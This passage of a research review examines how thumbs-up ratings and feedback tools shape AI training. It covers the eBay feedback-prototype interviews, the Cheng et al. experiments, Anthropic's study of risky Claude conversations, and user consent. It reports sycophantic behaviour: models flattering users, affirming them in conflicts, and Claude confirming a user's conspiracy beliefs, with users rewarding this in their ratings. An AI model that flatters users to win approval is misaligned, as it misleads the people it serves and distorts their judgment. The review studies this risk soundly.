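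Some products hid the rating buttons until the user hovered over a response or held a finger on it. Others asked for both praise and complaints on their website but only for complaints in their mobile app, so the balance of ratings would depend partly on which device people used. Lists of possible complaints included unclear terms such as "overactive refusal" and "being lazy", and often had no option for harm or bias. If someone presses thumbs-down but can't find a suitable reason, the developer doesn't learn what was wrong.

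The team used these findings to design a prototype with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, an optional list of eight reasons for a negative rating, and an optional text box. Users then saw a thank-you message and had six seconds to withdraw their feedback. The researchers tested the prototype in one-hour video interviews with 13 eBay users in the United States. Each participant watched a clip of an eBay AI feature, imagined a problem with it, such as an offensive or inaccurate response, and tried to report the problem while thinking aloud.

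All the participants noticed the thumbs buttons when these appeared below the response, but they disagreed about whether they were rating that response or the whole feature. Some participants with a more serious problem skipped the buttons and looked for a reporting menu or customer support, especially if they thought the buttons only recorded a vote. A model trained on thumbs ratings may therefore learn least from its most harmful responses.

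Participants generally liked having both the list of reasons and the text box. Several thought the company would be more likely to use their feedback if they filled in both, because the reasons would help sort it and the text would supply the details. Participants found short labels clearer than conversational ones, and a text label made the thumbs easier to notice. Most did not realise they could choose several reasons. Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the details optional, because people who think they have to explain a rating may leave without submitting one.

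These interviews are good for finding out what confuses people, but they do not show that the new design would produce more feedback or feedback from a wider range of users. The participants were reporting imaginary problems to researchers who paid them $50. They were aged 36 to 70, and five of the 13 used eBay's AI features less than once a year. eBay funded the research and employs two of the four authors.

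### When people prefer advice that may not help them

A better feedback tool can record more accurately what people like, but not whether the things they like help them. Finding that out requires measuring approval and benefit separately. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) provides a platform for doing this in programming. Its study of 243 participants measured how often programmers accepted a model's suggestions or copied its code, and how productive they were. Cursor's report on its Tab model, by contrast, covers only whether users accepted suggestions, not whether they finished their work sooner.

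Personal advice doesn't produce anything like a finished program, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how advice about a conflict affected what people believed and intended to do. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from Reddit, where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and read an AI response that either supported or criticised the poster. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

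The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after receiving the supportive response instead of the critical one. All four measures used seven-point scales, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance.

| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
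| Rating of the response's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the supportive model more. They were about equally likely to describe either model as objective or fair, so many probably did not notice that one model's responses favoured them. The supportive model's responses mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may be why people became less willing to apologise or make amends.

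The study is good evidence that people rate agreement more highly, but weaker evidence that agreement did harm. Nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some may have been right to feel justified. The study also compared agreement only with advice from a model told to find fault, and advice that weighed both sides might have received different ratings. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, but not whether they later apologised or were glad of the advice.

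Cheng and colleagues also found no personal trait that reliably changed how much people preferred the supportive model. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, by contrast, only a small group of susceptible users rewarded harmful encouragement. The advice in Cheng's experiments was much milder than that encouragement, but the finding suggests that a model could learn to flatter from ordinary users' ratings too.

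### How users rated risky conversations with Claude

Anthropic has looked for a similar pattern in real use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied conversations that could lead someone to believe something false or to leave moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that people were conspiring against them, and in others it wrote romantic messages that users sent word for word. Another version of Claude classified the conversations, and on a test set more than 95% of its labels were within one severity level of the label a person gave.

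Serious cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds, a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 (0.076%) of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated over roughly a year. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true across different subjects, so the difference did not arise simply because people rated conversations about relationships higher than those about software.

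Ratings differed when there were signs that harm had actually occurred. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief still received more approval than average. Those in which users had acted against their own values, or accepted a judgment that conflicted with those values, received much less. This is partly because the researchers often identified these cases from expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to praise it. Users can therefore report harm they have noticed by giving a thumbs-down, but they have no reason to complain about a false claim they still believe.

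This study is more realistic than Cheng's experiments but less controlled. Users were not randomly assigned to more or less risky responses, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. Users may have liked something else about these conversations, such as the emotional support. The results show that high approval is poor evidence that a conversation was safe, but they do not show that users would have rated a more careful response lower.

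### Whether annotators judge any better

Replacing users with annotators might not solve the problem. The people in Cheng's imagined disputes were paid to evaluate a response to somebody else's problem, much as annotators are. They rated the supportive response about 9% higher than the critical one, the same difference as among people discussing their own conflicts. However, they were asked to imagine themselves in the dispute, which may have made them more partial than an ordinary annotator.

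Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested a preference model, another name for a reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgment, generated 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more responses did not much change how often such behaviour occurred. The preference model therefore did not favour these responses, as users apparently did, but it did not guard against them either. This is only indirect evidence about annotators, because developers now often also use AI-generated data in this kind of training.

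One advantage of annotators is that developers can give them instructions. The paid reviewers of ChatGPT's answers, for example, work to criteria that limit excessive flattery. A company can't ask its users to follow such rules, but it can combine their ratings with other rewards. Ignoring users altogether would be unwise, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that user complaints can lead to corrections that model judges often fail to recognise as better.

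### What users know about how their feedback is used

People can make an informed choice about giving feedback only if they know what will happen to it. In most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined, users could not tell from the feedback tool whether their feedback would train the model for everyone or only adjust their own recommendations, who would see it, or how much of the conversation would go with it. Some tools showed a privacy notice, but usually only after the user had pressed thumbs up or thumbs down, and in some cases the product had already sent the rating by then.

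Many of the 13 people who tried the prototype expected eBay to receive the AI's response and the messages that led to it. Only two mentioned that it might also receive information they had not entered, such as their location or purchase history. Most were not very worried about giving feedback under their own name, and some wanted eBay to be able to contact them. When the researchers showed them a switch for withholding their user ID, a few doubted it would work.

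Anthropic stores rated conversations for longer than others, so Sharma, McCain and colleagues used them to study changes over time. People who rate their conversations therefore have more influence on what the company can learn about past use, as well as on any model it trains on their ratings.

Consent rules affect whose behaviour a model can learn from. If a company uses everyone's conversations unless they opt out, the data will include people who never open the settings, whereas an opt-in rule limits it to people who take the trouble to agree. Excluding business customers would leave fewer examples of professional work. Each of these rules could be justified on privacy grounds and still make the training data less representative.

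Training on the user's own device, which Kongsilp had in mind for very small models, would avoid some of these problems. The developer would not need to collect the user's reactions, and other people's ratings would not affect that user's copy of the model. But a user who rarely reacted would give the model little to learn from, and one person's corrections would not help anyone else unless the device shared what it had learned. The model could also still learn to flatter its owner, and the developer would be less likely to notice.
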